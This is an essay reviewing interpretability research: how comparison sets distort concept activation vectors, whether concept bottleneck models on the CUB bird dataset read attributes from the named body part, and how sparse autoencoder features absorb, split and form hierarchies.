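This conclusion assumes that the network ignores red. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it is "unlikely" to use red because it correctly classified all 2,374 pictures that contain striped triangles in a test set of 5,000.

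I.e., three rules that a network might have learned for E2 need comparing:

- *Striped and red.* This rule would miss every blue or green striped triangle, so the result rules it out.
- *Striped and triangular.* This rule makes no mistakes.
- *Striped, and either triangular or red.* This rule makes no mistakes either, because every red object in E2 is a triangle.

The last two rules give different answers only for objects such as a striped red circle, and E2 contains none. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but the network may still use it. Red could also raise the output for striped triangles that the network would have recognized anyway, which would cause no errors. In either case, the high score for "red" would be correct.

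Elements usually guards against this because it has a class for every combination of concepts, so a network has to keep the concepts apart to be accurate. But E2 drops twelve of the 69 classes, including "red circles" and "spotted red squares". A network that treated red as a sign of a triangle would have made errors on these classes.

Kim and colleagues used a more direct test in an earlier experiment. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words written on them, then removed the words to see whether accuracy fell. A triangle's colour cannot be removed in the same way, but it is easy to change. If the "striped triangles" output stays the same when a blue striped triangle turns red, the network probably does not use red. Comparing red and blue triangles with red and blue circles would be better still, although the red circles would be unlike anything in the E2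 network's training data.

Building the E1 network's "red" vector from E2's example pictures would also help. This network presumably does not confuse red with triangles, so if its "red" score for striped triangles rose as a result, the pictures alone would be enough to cause the problem.

My best guess would be that the pictures explain most of the effect, but the accuracy figures can't settle it.

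### Why "red" also means "not blue" and "not green"

Nicolson and colleagues noticed that vectors for different colours often have negative similarity. They conclude that the "red" vector also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and suggest that the network has learned to store mutually exclusive colours in opposing directions.

There is a simpler possible cause. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, analyse a version of the concept vector that is just a difference between two averages:

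v = (average activation for the concept) − (average activation for the comparison pictures)

They show that ridge regression, a common linear classifier, gives almost the same direction when the two sets are equal in size and the penalty on large weights is strong.

Suppose a network represents red, green and blue by three perpendicular directions of equal length, r, g and b. The red examples average r. Random pictures contain all three colours equally, so they average (r + g + b)/3. In E1, shapes and textures occur equally often in both sets and cancel out. The result is:

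v_red = r − (r + g + b)/3 = (2r − g − b)/3

Green and blue enter the "red" vector with a minus sign because they are in the comparison pictures. The "red" and "green" vectors have a cosine similarity of −1/2, even though this network keeps the colours themselves perpendicular. With n equally common colours the similarity is −1/(n − 1), so it would be −0.2 for the six colours in the standard version of Elements. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in that version. These similarities are not good evidence that their network stores colours in opposing directions, as they suggest, although it may also do so.

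The extra content can distort a TCAV score. For example, an output might fall when something is blue and not depend on red. A step along v_red reduces blue, so the output rises, and "red" gets the maximum score of 1.

### No comparison set is neutral

Researchers describe a concept vector by the examples they chose for it, but the comparison pictures shape it just as much. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of these pictures "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. To show a worst case, they built an attack that manipulates the vector to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. Even without an attack, the vector depends on which random pictures a researcher draws, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes.

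Researchers also use different comparison sets. *ConEx* (2026) compares each concept with examples of the other concepts. Kim and colleagues sometimes did the same, comparing stripes with dots and mesh, for instance. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) allows omitting the comparison set when a concept's opposite is hard to define, and sets the second average to zero instead. That would remove "not blue" from the "red" vector, but the vector would then contain everything else the red pictures have in common, including that they show objects.

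*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that other concepts should not influence the boundary if both sets are representative of the data in every other respect. The examples of "red" meet this condition for shape in E1 but can't in E2, because no red circles exist there.

Real photographs seldom meet this condition. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "sidewalk" was unusually similar to the one for "hedge", and many of their hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path or road. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports groups of face attributes whose vectors point in similar or opposite directions.

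### Regular streaks, irregular streaks and no streaks

Nicolson and colleagues then turned to a medical example. They trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and built concept vectors from a separate collection of skin pictures in which experts had labelled twelve clinical concepts. Ten of these form pairs, such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks". Each label in this pair combines a component of the lesion, the streaks, with a quality of that component, their regularity. (Labels for birds, such as "black wing", have the same form.)

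They first used random skin pictures for comparison. The classifiers were right on only 50–65% of new pictures, where guessing would give 50%. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) suggests this is because random comparison pictures work well only if the concept is rare, and these concepts are common.

That can't be the full explanation. If a share f of the comparison pictures shows the concept, a classifier that detects it perfectly will be wrong about those pictures and have an accuracy of 1 − f/2. Streaks can't be labeled both "regular" and "irregular", so at least one of these labels applies to no more than half the comparison pictures, and its classifier could reach 75% or more. The network may represent these concepts poorly, or 70 example pictures per concept may be too few.

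The researchers next used comparison pictures that experts had marked "absent", meaning the lesion had no streaks at all. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, still below the 80–90% for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, three simple features that might mislead the network.

Higher accuracy looks like progress, but it came with a change in what the vectors meant. The thesis gives the similarities for one late layer:

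| Pair of vectors | Random comparison | "Absent" comparison |
|---|---|---|
| regular and irregular streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| regular and irregular dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| typical and atypical pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| regular and irregular vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| regular and irregular pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| irregular streaks and atypical pigmentation | 0.13 | 0.10 |
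| irregular streaks and irregular dots and globules | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| irregular streaks and irregular pigment network | 0.14 | 0.09 |

These numbers are small, but even two vectors for the *same* concept, trained with different comparison pictures, had an average similarity of only about 0.3 when those pictures were random and 0.4 when they were "absent" ones.

With the "absent" pictures, all five pairs of opposites became more similar. Nicolson and colleagues put this down to the shared comparison set and conclude that the vectors do not represent what their labels name. The difference of averages suggests what they may represent instead. Write s for the activation pattern that streaks produce, and p and q for whatever regularity and irregularity add:

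- regular streaks − no streaks = s + p
- irregular streaks − no streaks = s + q
- regular streaks − irregular streaks = p − q

The first two vectors share s, so each partly detects streaks of any kind. Only the third vector isolates the quality. Kim and colleagues' method of comparing one concept with another would produce that vector directly.

With random pictures, by contrast, "irregular streaks" is hardly similar to "regular streaks" but fairly similar to three other labels for irregular things. Many random pictures contain streaks, so some of s probably cancels out, and more of the quality remains. That quality could be "looks malignant" rather than irregularity, because irregular features are warning signs of melanoma and the network's task was to spot melanoma. Lesions with irregular streaks may also tend to have irregular pigment.

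The same caution applies to s. Pictures with and without stripes may differ in other ways, and the vectors would pick up those differences too.

Most worryingly, the TCAV scores looked fine. The irregular and atypical concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many scores agreed across layers, and they were similar with either comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues still decided that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores. A researcher who looked only at the scores would probably have reported that the network reasons like a doctor.

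### What the recommended checks can catch

Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating vectors for several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, remembering that a high TCAV score may come from entanglement, and mapping which regions of the image contribute to a vector.

These checks are cheap and would have caught the problem with the skin vectors. Each has limits when concepts overlap:

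- **Several layers.** Disagreement between layers is a useful warning. In one Elements class, "cross" seemed to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Agreement is less informative, since the untrustworthy skin vectors often agreed.
- **Expected similarities.** The researchers expected opposites such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" to have negative similarity, or at least to be less similar to each other than to other concepts. But both labels name streaks, so with "absent" pictures for comparison some positive similarity is what one should expect. To know which result would be alarming, a researcher needs to know that the labels share a component and differ in a quality, and a plain list of labels doesn't record this.
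- **Maps of regions.** These worked for dark corners, whose vectors drew mostly on the corners of the picture in earlier layers. The vectors for all the medical concepts drew on the centre, where the lesion is. A map can't separate streaks from their regularity, because the two are in the same place.

Varying the example pictures is a stronger remedy. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) gives another reason to choose them carefully, since different sets of example pictures led to very different explanations of the same network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes adjusting the vectors afterwards to make them more nearly perpendicular, which may help when the data contain at least some red circles or blue triangles. In E3, one could easily make two perpendicular vectors, but no picture in the dataset would show which one represented red.

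## Bird attributes: is wing colour read from the wing?

A label that names both a property and the thing that has it should be harder to misapply than "black" alone. The best-known vocabulary of such labels describes birds. It comes from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, known as CUB, for which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Online workers marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, crown and belly, and answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird. Each possible answer counts as a separate yes-or-no attribute, so the question about belly colour gives 15 attributes and all the questions together give 312.

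An attribute such as "wing colour: blue" combines a part (the wing), a property (colour) and a value (blue). Biologists similarly record an anatomical entity together with a quality. A few CUB attributes, such as size and primary colour, describe the whole bird.

### Predicting a species from 112 answers

CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built to make a network's reasons visible. The first stage, g, turns a photograph x into one score per concept. The second stage, f, predicts the species from those scores alone:

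ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For birds, f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. If a birdwatcher sees that the model has the wing colour wrong, she can correct that score, and the prediction may change. Koh and colleagues' models identified the species correctly in 76–80% of the photographs, depending on how the two stages were trained, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. The models predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly.

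The models use a shortened list of attributes. Each photograph was described by only one worker, who was not a bird expert, and one worker might write "red" where another would write "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. They then dropped attributes that applied to fewer than ten species. This left 112 attributes, which still belong to 28 questions, according to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

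The vote removed some noise, but it also gave every photograph of a species the same 112 answers, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head still has a "correct" tail colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted answers match the original ones for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that is 97% accurate on the voted answers must therefore get many of them from something other than the attribute itself.

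### What the names record and training ignores

Compound labels keep information that Network Dissection lost when it merged its labels. The label "wing colour: black" includes both the colour and the part it belongs to. CUB also gives the wing's position, so researchers can check whether a score depends on the wing.

The names also show how two attributes are related:

| Pair of attributes | What they share | What a person can infer |
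|---|---|---|
| wing blue, wing brown | part and dimension | usually only one is true |
| wing blue, wing striped | part | both describe the same feathers |
| wing blue, back blue | property | they describe different feathers, and either could be true alone |
| belly yellow, underparts yellow | property, and one part lies inside the other | they are partly the same observation |

A standard model gets none of this information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes how the single question about wing colour becomes separate outputs for red, brown and so on. Training compares each output with its own yes-or-no label. Replacing the 112 attribute names with the numbers 1 to 112 would produce exactly the same network.

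Koh and colleagues had to restore some of the structure among the concepts when they simulated corrections by a human expert, since it would be odd for an expert to tell a model that a wing is not red without also telling it the wing's colour. They noted that many of the concepts "encode the same underlying property", grouped attributes whose names began the same way, and corrected each group together. This grouping links "wing blue" to "wing brown" but not to "wing striped" or "back blue".

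Ignoring a shared part can also make attributes compete inside the network. Saralajew and colleagues tested models that score a concept by the cosine similarity between its concept vector and the network's features at one place in the picture. If the vectors for "wing blue" and "wing striped" are perpendicular, the squares of the two similarities can't add up to more than 1, so the similarities can't both exceed about 0.71, even though a wing can be both blue and striped. In a network that used small patches, giving every concept its own features raised concept accuracy from 77% to 90%.

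Putting more into each label does not always improve it. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) generates labels by listing twelve parts of a bird and asking GPT-4, a language model, for the possible colours, shapes and patterns of each. It keeps colour and shape apart but merges colour with pattern, which gives labels such as "striped black head". The label names the part that has these properties, but a reader cannot tell from a high score whether the stripes, the black or only the combination mattered.

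### Covering the tail

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept scores depend on the right part of the picture. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of features (here, pixels) that is enough to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the concept's score. For a property of the whole bird, such as its size, the region is the whole picture, so the test can't detect a failure of locality.

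They began with drawings of one, two, four or eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes varied independently, so none could be predicted from the others. The researchers then searched for the change outside a concept's region that would move the concept's score the most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the networks had perfect accuracy, the score moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters or how much of the picture each unit could respond to, at least in convolutional networks. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to such changes while it learns, did not solve the problem.

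This harsh test shows that pixels elsewhere can change a score, but it doesn't show that they normally do. In a second test, the researchers compared a picture with another that had the same answer for a concept but the most different score. Scores became more consistent when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half the available combinations, the largest difference averaged about 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for the photographs. But the two pictures may show different tails as well as different backgrounds, so this test gives less evidence about where a tail score comes from.

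The third test is the most relevant to wing colour. In the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around one part, within a radius of 30% of the picture's width, except for pixels closer to another part. They measured how much a concept's score changed when they covered its own part, and compared this with the change when they covered a different part. They repeated the test on the drawings and on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

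| Pictures | Model | Change when the relevant area is covered | Change when another area is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawn shapes | standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| drawn shapes | concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| birds | standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| birds | concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| everyday scenes | standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| everyday scenes | concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

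A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly because the adversarial changes affected them less (an average of 0.72 for the drawings, compared with 1.00 for the standard model). But the masking results for the same drawings favour the standard model, which responded almost ten times as strongly to the relevant shape as to another one, while the embedding model responded almost equally to both. The two tests measure different things, and the masking test is closer to what someone reading an explanation wants to know.

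For birds, the concern is the last column, which should be near zero but is almost as high as the third. Small changes in the third column are expected, because most attributes are absent from any given bird, and a wing that was not red is still not red when it is covered. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of "yes" to "no" labels at about 1 to 9. Even if a model read every attribute from the right part, and all its "yes" scores dropped to zero when that part was covered, the average change would be only about 0.1.

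Covering the tail hardly affected confident predictions of tail colour. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the colour from the chest or another part, perhaps because some photographs do not show the tail. The majority vote makes this more likely, since it rewards a model for giving the right tail colour even when the tail is not visible.

### Why not use the chest?

One could object that predicting tail colour from the chest is good inference. If white chests and white tails go together, a model that uses the chest will be right more often, especially when a branch hides the tail.

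Raman and colleagues accept that such predictions can be accurate, but argue that a concept score should reflect the presence of the concept and not something correlated with it. Otherwise nobody can use the score to explain the prediction, and the score is less robust to changes in other parts of the picture. They distinguish locality from the general problem of spurious correlations. People usually worry that spurious correlations will make a model fail on new data, whereas locality matters for the explanation even if the model never makes a mistake. The drawn shapes had no correlations to exploit, yet changes elsewhere in the picture could still affect the scores.

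They also prove a theorem about how accurate indirect prediction can be. Suppose a model gets some concepts exactly right, and they provide s clues to an unknown concept. Each clue is present in at least a share β of pictures and, when present, gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some rule can predict the unknown concept from the clues alone with

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. A model could therefore predict tail colour correctly about 92% of the time without using any pixels from the tail. The proof assumes that the clues are independent, but bird attributes are not, so the real error could be higher. Even so, high concept accuracy does not show that a model used the part of the image the concept describes.

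Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the score is for. The inference is useful for finding out the colour of a hidden tail. But if the model inferred the blue tail from the bird's resemblance to a blue jay, it is circular to cite the tail as the reason the model predicted "blue jay".

### Changing one attribute of a bird

Covering a part leaves a strange hole in the picture. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 38,400 realistic generated pictures of birds from 33 species, each with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given such a request, image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the altered jay and one of a bird on which a yellow crown looked natural, and linked the two processes in the early steps. An automatic filter and human checkers removed the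 failures.

They then tested several models on the new attribute and the one it had replaced:

| | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the old one |
|---|---|---|
| standard bottleneck, voted labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| standard bottleneck, labels for each image | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| people | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little unfair, because a coin toss would also wrongly detect half of the attributes a bird lacks. The last column is more informative. The first model was about 97% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, but it still predicted the old attribute almost half the time after the researchers had removed it. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model predicted exactly the concepts that belong to blue jays,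 including a blue crown.

Some of the errors may be due to the pictures being synthetic. But people had little trouble with them, and unfamiliar-looking pictures would not obviously make a model predict a blue crown in particular.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the place that the scores come from. They built a network in which each score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide, so they could trace a high score to its exact source. They trained one version on the voted labels and another on the original labels for each photograph. For correctly detected attributes, they then checked how often the source lay within about 34 pixels of the right part:

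| Part named in the attribute | Voted labels | Labels for each image |
|---|---|---|
| head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |

With the voted labels, this network usually did not read wing colour from the wing. It mostly used the head for wing, body and tail attributes, presumably because the head is a good indicator of species and the species determines all the voted labels. Labels for each image helped, but they did not fix the problem for tails and legs, which are small and hard to locate on a coarse grid.

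The researchers also tested pairs of attributes that share a property but name different parts, such as a blue wing and a blue back. The place in the image that a score came from was closer to the attribute's own part than to the other part 52% of the time with voted labels and 57% with labels for each image, where chance is 50%. The part named in the label had almost no influence on which area of the image the first network used.

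Standard bottleneck and concept embedding models don't allow this kind of tracing, so Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model by blurring parts of the picture. They included only attributes that the bird had, which avoids the problem with averages in the masking test. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using that part, but it lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random area.

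To test whether a model reads wing colour from the wing, a researcher has to recolour only the wing and check that the score for "wing black" rises while the score for "back black" stays the same. Recolouring the whole bird would be a weaker test, because the scores for a black wing, back and belly should all rise even if the model reads all three from the belly.

### How many pieces of evidence?

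Suppose a bottleneck model identifies a warbler and lists four reasons: yellow belly, yellow breast, yellow underparts and yellow as the primary colour. Saralajew and colleagues' guide to the attributes matches "underparts" to the belly and breast, so the third reason mostly repeats the first two. The fourth summarizes the whole bird and will often repeat them as well. The list therefore contains perhaps two separate observations. If the model inferred both from a yellow head, they rest on a single observation that the list omits.

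How confident a reader should be depends on whether the four reasons are independent. If each reason favours one species over another by 3 to 1, four independent reasons together favour it by 81 to 1, but four that repeat one observation still favour it by only 3 to 1.

The names alone show that the 112 outputs cover at most 28 separate questions, and fewer if overlapping parts such as the belly and the underparts are counted together. With the voted labels, the limit is much lower, because the species determines all 112 answers. There are only 200 species, so the answers for a photograph contain at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information, which is less than eight independent yes-or-no questions could provide.

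In the worst case, the model recognizes the species first and the concept scores list that species' usual attributes. The scores then give no independent reasons for the conclusion, because they all follow from it. Saralajew and colleagues provide some evidence that real models tend to work this way. Classifiers given people's answers for each photograph identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while a simple classifier given the scores of a standard bottleneck model trained on voted labels reached 69%. Some of this gap has other explanations, since the human answers are noisy and scores can capture shades that a yes or no leaves out. But when the researchers limited a network to small patches and trained it only to predict concepts, the figure fell to 43%.

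To count the pieces of evidence behind a prediction, a researcher can change one thing at a time and see which scores move together. Blurring can separate "wing blue" from "back blue", but not from "wing striped". To separate two properties of the same part, the researcher has to change one and preserve the other, for example by turning a blue striped wing into a brown striped one. If the score for blue falls and the score for stripes does not, the wing's colour and its stripes are two pieces of evidence.

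## Sparse autoencoders: nested features and features for combinations

The 112 bird attributes existed before anyone trained a model on them. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from a network's activations, and people then look for words to describe those features.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input, x, is the list of activations in one layer of the network under study. An encoder turns x into another list, usually a longer one, with a number f(x) for every feature in the dictionary. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. Each feature also has a direction d in activation space, and a decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features (b is a constant):

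x̂ = f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + b

The usual training objective for a sparse autoencoder combines a penalty for poor reconstruction with a penalty for using many features or large activations (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). "Top-K" versions drop the second penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

Neither penalty depends on words. After training, researchers or a language model look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a label. Because nobody has to list the concepts in advance, the method can turn up unexpected ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, recommends it for that purpose. But the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active features, so there is no reason to expect exactly one feature for each kind, part or property.

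### Why a general feature goes quiet

Suppose a network represents every animal by a direction a. For dogs it adds a second direction, d, perpendicular to a and also of length 1. A cat then produces the activations a, and a dog produces a + d. Two dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Active for a cat | Active for a dog | Average number of active features | Average sum of activations |
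|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | "animal" at 1 | "animal" at 1, "dog" at 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | "animal" at 1 | "dog" at 1.41 | 1.0 | 1.08 |

The averages assume that one animal in five is a dog. The second dictionary has the lower average on both measures, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by computing the "animal" activation from the direction a − d, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

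The "animal" feature has become a feature for animals other than dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has taken over some of the cases the general one would otherwise cover. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because "Lily" has its own feature.

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that became three features in a larger dictionary. In the animal example, a dictionary with an entry for every species would not need a general animal feature.

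Both effects make labels misleading. Someone who sees cats, horses and pigeons among a feature's strongest examples will label it "animal". If the feature does not activate on dogs, they may wrongly conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals, when the "dog" feature now contains the animal direction. Splitting can cause double counting, since one concept in a small dictionary can look like three separate concepts in a large one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) deals with this by matching each human attribute to a group of features instead of a single one. It then checks whether the matched features respond correctly to pairs of images that differ in exactly one concept.

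### What happens in trained autoencoders

The calculation describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) invented 256 features in a 64-dimensional space and nested some of them in pairs, so that the child never occurred without its parent. In 200 training runs, no autoencoder recovered all the features, but none merged two features into one either. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly by using roughly 10 to 28 times as many active features as necessary. The same thing happened when no features were nested, so the experiment provides little evidence about absorption in particular, but it does show that calculating the best possible dictionary can't replace examining trained ones.

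Real autoencoders do show absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. With 512 features, a single feature for the prefix "a" caught between 88% and 100% of the cases that began with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, the "a" feature caught only 24% of the "ab" cases, 34% of the "ap" cases and 39% of the "as" cases. Those three prefixes now had their own features, and each new direction contained some of the "a" direction, just as the lower-loss "dog" direction contains a. "Ah" still had no feature of its own, and the "a" feature caught all the "ah" cases.

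The "a" feature recovered in still larger dictionaries. Its decline also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features per text as the largest one. This fits the calculation, because an autoencoder that can use plenty of active features gains little by using one fewer. A general feature may therefore be missing because of the researcher's settings rather than because of anything in the network.

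Real features may not nest as neatly as dogs and animals, however. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one, the feature for words starting with "s" missed 682 test tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with "s". One other feature, which responded to "st", accounted for 306 of these. "St" looks like a narrower concept than "s", but only 56% of this feature's tokens began with "s", and it also fired on "isStatic" and "RestController". The two features overlap, but neither is nested in the other.

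In the 31 autoencoders that had absorbing features, almost none of those features was nested in the general feature it took over from. That result is partly automatic, because a specific feature that fires where the general one does not can't have all its activations inside the general one's. The better evidence against nesting is that about half the tokens that absorbing features fired on did not start with the relevant letter.

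Zhang and colleagues also found that when the general feature doesn't fire in a Top-K autoencoder, it often still has a positive score but is outranked by other features. With k = 20, on tokens where a specific feature fired and the general one did not, the general feature's score before the cut-off was positive 85–96% of the time, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. Checking these scores too would help a researcher tell whether "animal" is really absent for dogs.

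### Seven requirements and six autoencoders

Several research groups have tried to prevent absorption by building a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared their methods in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They set seven requirements, which they illustrate with tennis:

| Requirement | For a parent "tennis" and a child "tennis racket" |
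|---|---|
| interpretability | a person can understand what each feature stands for |
| abstractness | "tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| sibling similarity | the children of "tennis" are related to one another |
| implication | when "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is too |
| dominance | "tennis" is usually at least as active as "tennis racket" |
| refinement | when "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is |
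| correlation | the more active its children are, the more active "tennis" is |

They trained six types of autoencoder on a collection of captioned web images, using activations from three models. CLIP learned from images and text together, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that can also read images. CLIP and DINOv2 provided one list of activations per image, while Gemma-4 provided one for each of an image's 280 patches.

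Only one of the six types comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers drew a link from parent to child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity. They removed very small groups, parents with a suspiciously large number of children, and direct links that merely duplicated a longer chain. For CLIP, the average results over three runs were:

| Type | How it works | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
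|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | keeps the 64 most active features | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | gives groups of features different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | has to rebuild the input from its first 96 features, then its first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | has to rebuild the input from the 64 most active features, then the top 128, and so on | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
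| H-SAE | gives each of 361 general features 16 children | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | picks one feature at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | none | none |

Most of the hierarchies are shallow. MP-SAE has none for CLIP, probably because each feature it picks explains what the earlier ones missed, so similar features rarely activate together.

The 90% rule nearly guarantees that the implication requirement is met, but it also hides the worst cases of absorption. In the lower-loss dictionary from the calculation, "animal" and "dog" are never active together, so this procedure would leave them unconnected.

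Among the pairs that remain, Grandien and colleagues found a milder problem, which they call soft absorption. Both features are active, but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. A small change to the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the "dog" feature has the direction a/2 + d, and a picture contains dog to a degree c. Then:

a + c·d = (1 − c/2)·a + c·(a/2 + d)

The "animal" feature is active at 0.8 for a picture that is only slightly dog-like (c = 0.4), but at 0.5 for an unmistakable dog (c = 1). A penalty on total activation encourages this drop. A Top-K rule neither encourages nor discourages it, because the reconstruction is still perfect and still uses two features.

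The two "Matryoshka" types, ArchMSAE and ActMSAE, reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption. In H-SAE, a child feature can fire only when its parent does, but the children often had no clear meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images for one of its children had nothing obvious in common. The general pattern was similar across all three networks studied, which suggests that the training method matters more than the network.

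ActMSAE produced the deepest hierarchy, but much of that depth may be repetition. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its features were active together with their closest sibling in more than half of the images that activated either one. Treating all of these features as separate concepts would probably count some concepts twice.

### Eggs under chickens, angels under birds

One of ActMSAE's hierarchies for CLIP has a feature for birds at the top, one for chickens below it, and features for roosters, hens and eggs below that. A rooster is a kind of chicken, but an egg is neither a kind of chicken nor, once laid, part of one.

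Angels also appear under birds, probably because they have wings and feathers, as Grandien and colleagues suggest. If so, "birds" may be the wrong label for the parent feature. A feature for feathered wings should respond to both sparrows and angels, but the parent would then represent a part, and its children would represent wholes that have that part.

All these links fit the study's definition of a hierarchy, in which a child is "more specific" than its parent and typically implies it. The definition explicitly includes relations other than "is a kind of". For example, a tennis racket counts as a specific aspect of tennis, though it is equipment for playing the game rather than a kind of tennis or, on most views, a part of it.

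Grandien and colleagues note that a model may reasonably be more confident that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They treat this as an exception to the dominance requirement, but it also means that the model doesn't treat eggs as implying chickens, because if one thing implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If activations behaved like probabilities, dominance could help separate true implication from loose association. It still could not separate kinds from parts, because both can be true implications.

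The abstractness score has a similar limit. It rates a feature as more specific if the images that activate it are more alike. In a test on ImageNet's hierarchy, which consists of kinds, it ordered parent and child correctly for 94% of the links. But close-ups of eggs also look more alike than pictures of chickens do, so the score could easily rank "egg" as if it were a specific kind of chicken.

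### Why co-activation can't identify the relation

The difficulty is general. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them show cats, and no other animals appear. Four more features are each active in 200 photographs:

| Feature | Share of its photographs that show a cat | Share of cat photographs in which it is active | Relation to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese | 100% | 20% | a kind of cat |
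| paw | 100% | 20% | a part of a cat |
| tabby | 100% | 20% | a property of a cat's coat |
| scratching post | 92% | 18.4% | something cats use |

All four pass the 90% rule and would become children of "cat", but they pass for different reasons. A Siamese *is* the cat in the photograph. A paw belongs to a larger animal that the photograph also shows. A tabby pattern can exist only in fur, and here only cats have fur. In a whole image, however, these cases look the same because each one is just two things present together.

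Comparing how much of the parent each child covers does not distinguish parts from kinds. Paws might be visible in 90% of the cat photographs, but so might Siamese cats if a breeder took the photographs. Using image patches, as with Gemma-4, can show that paws cover less of the picture than cats do. But a patch that shows a paw also shows part of a cat, so paws still pass the same test as Siamese cats.

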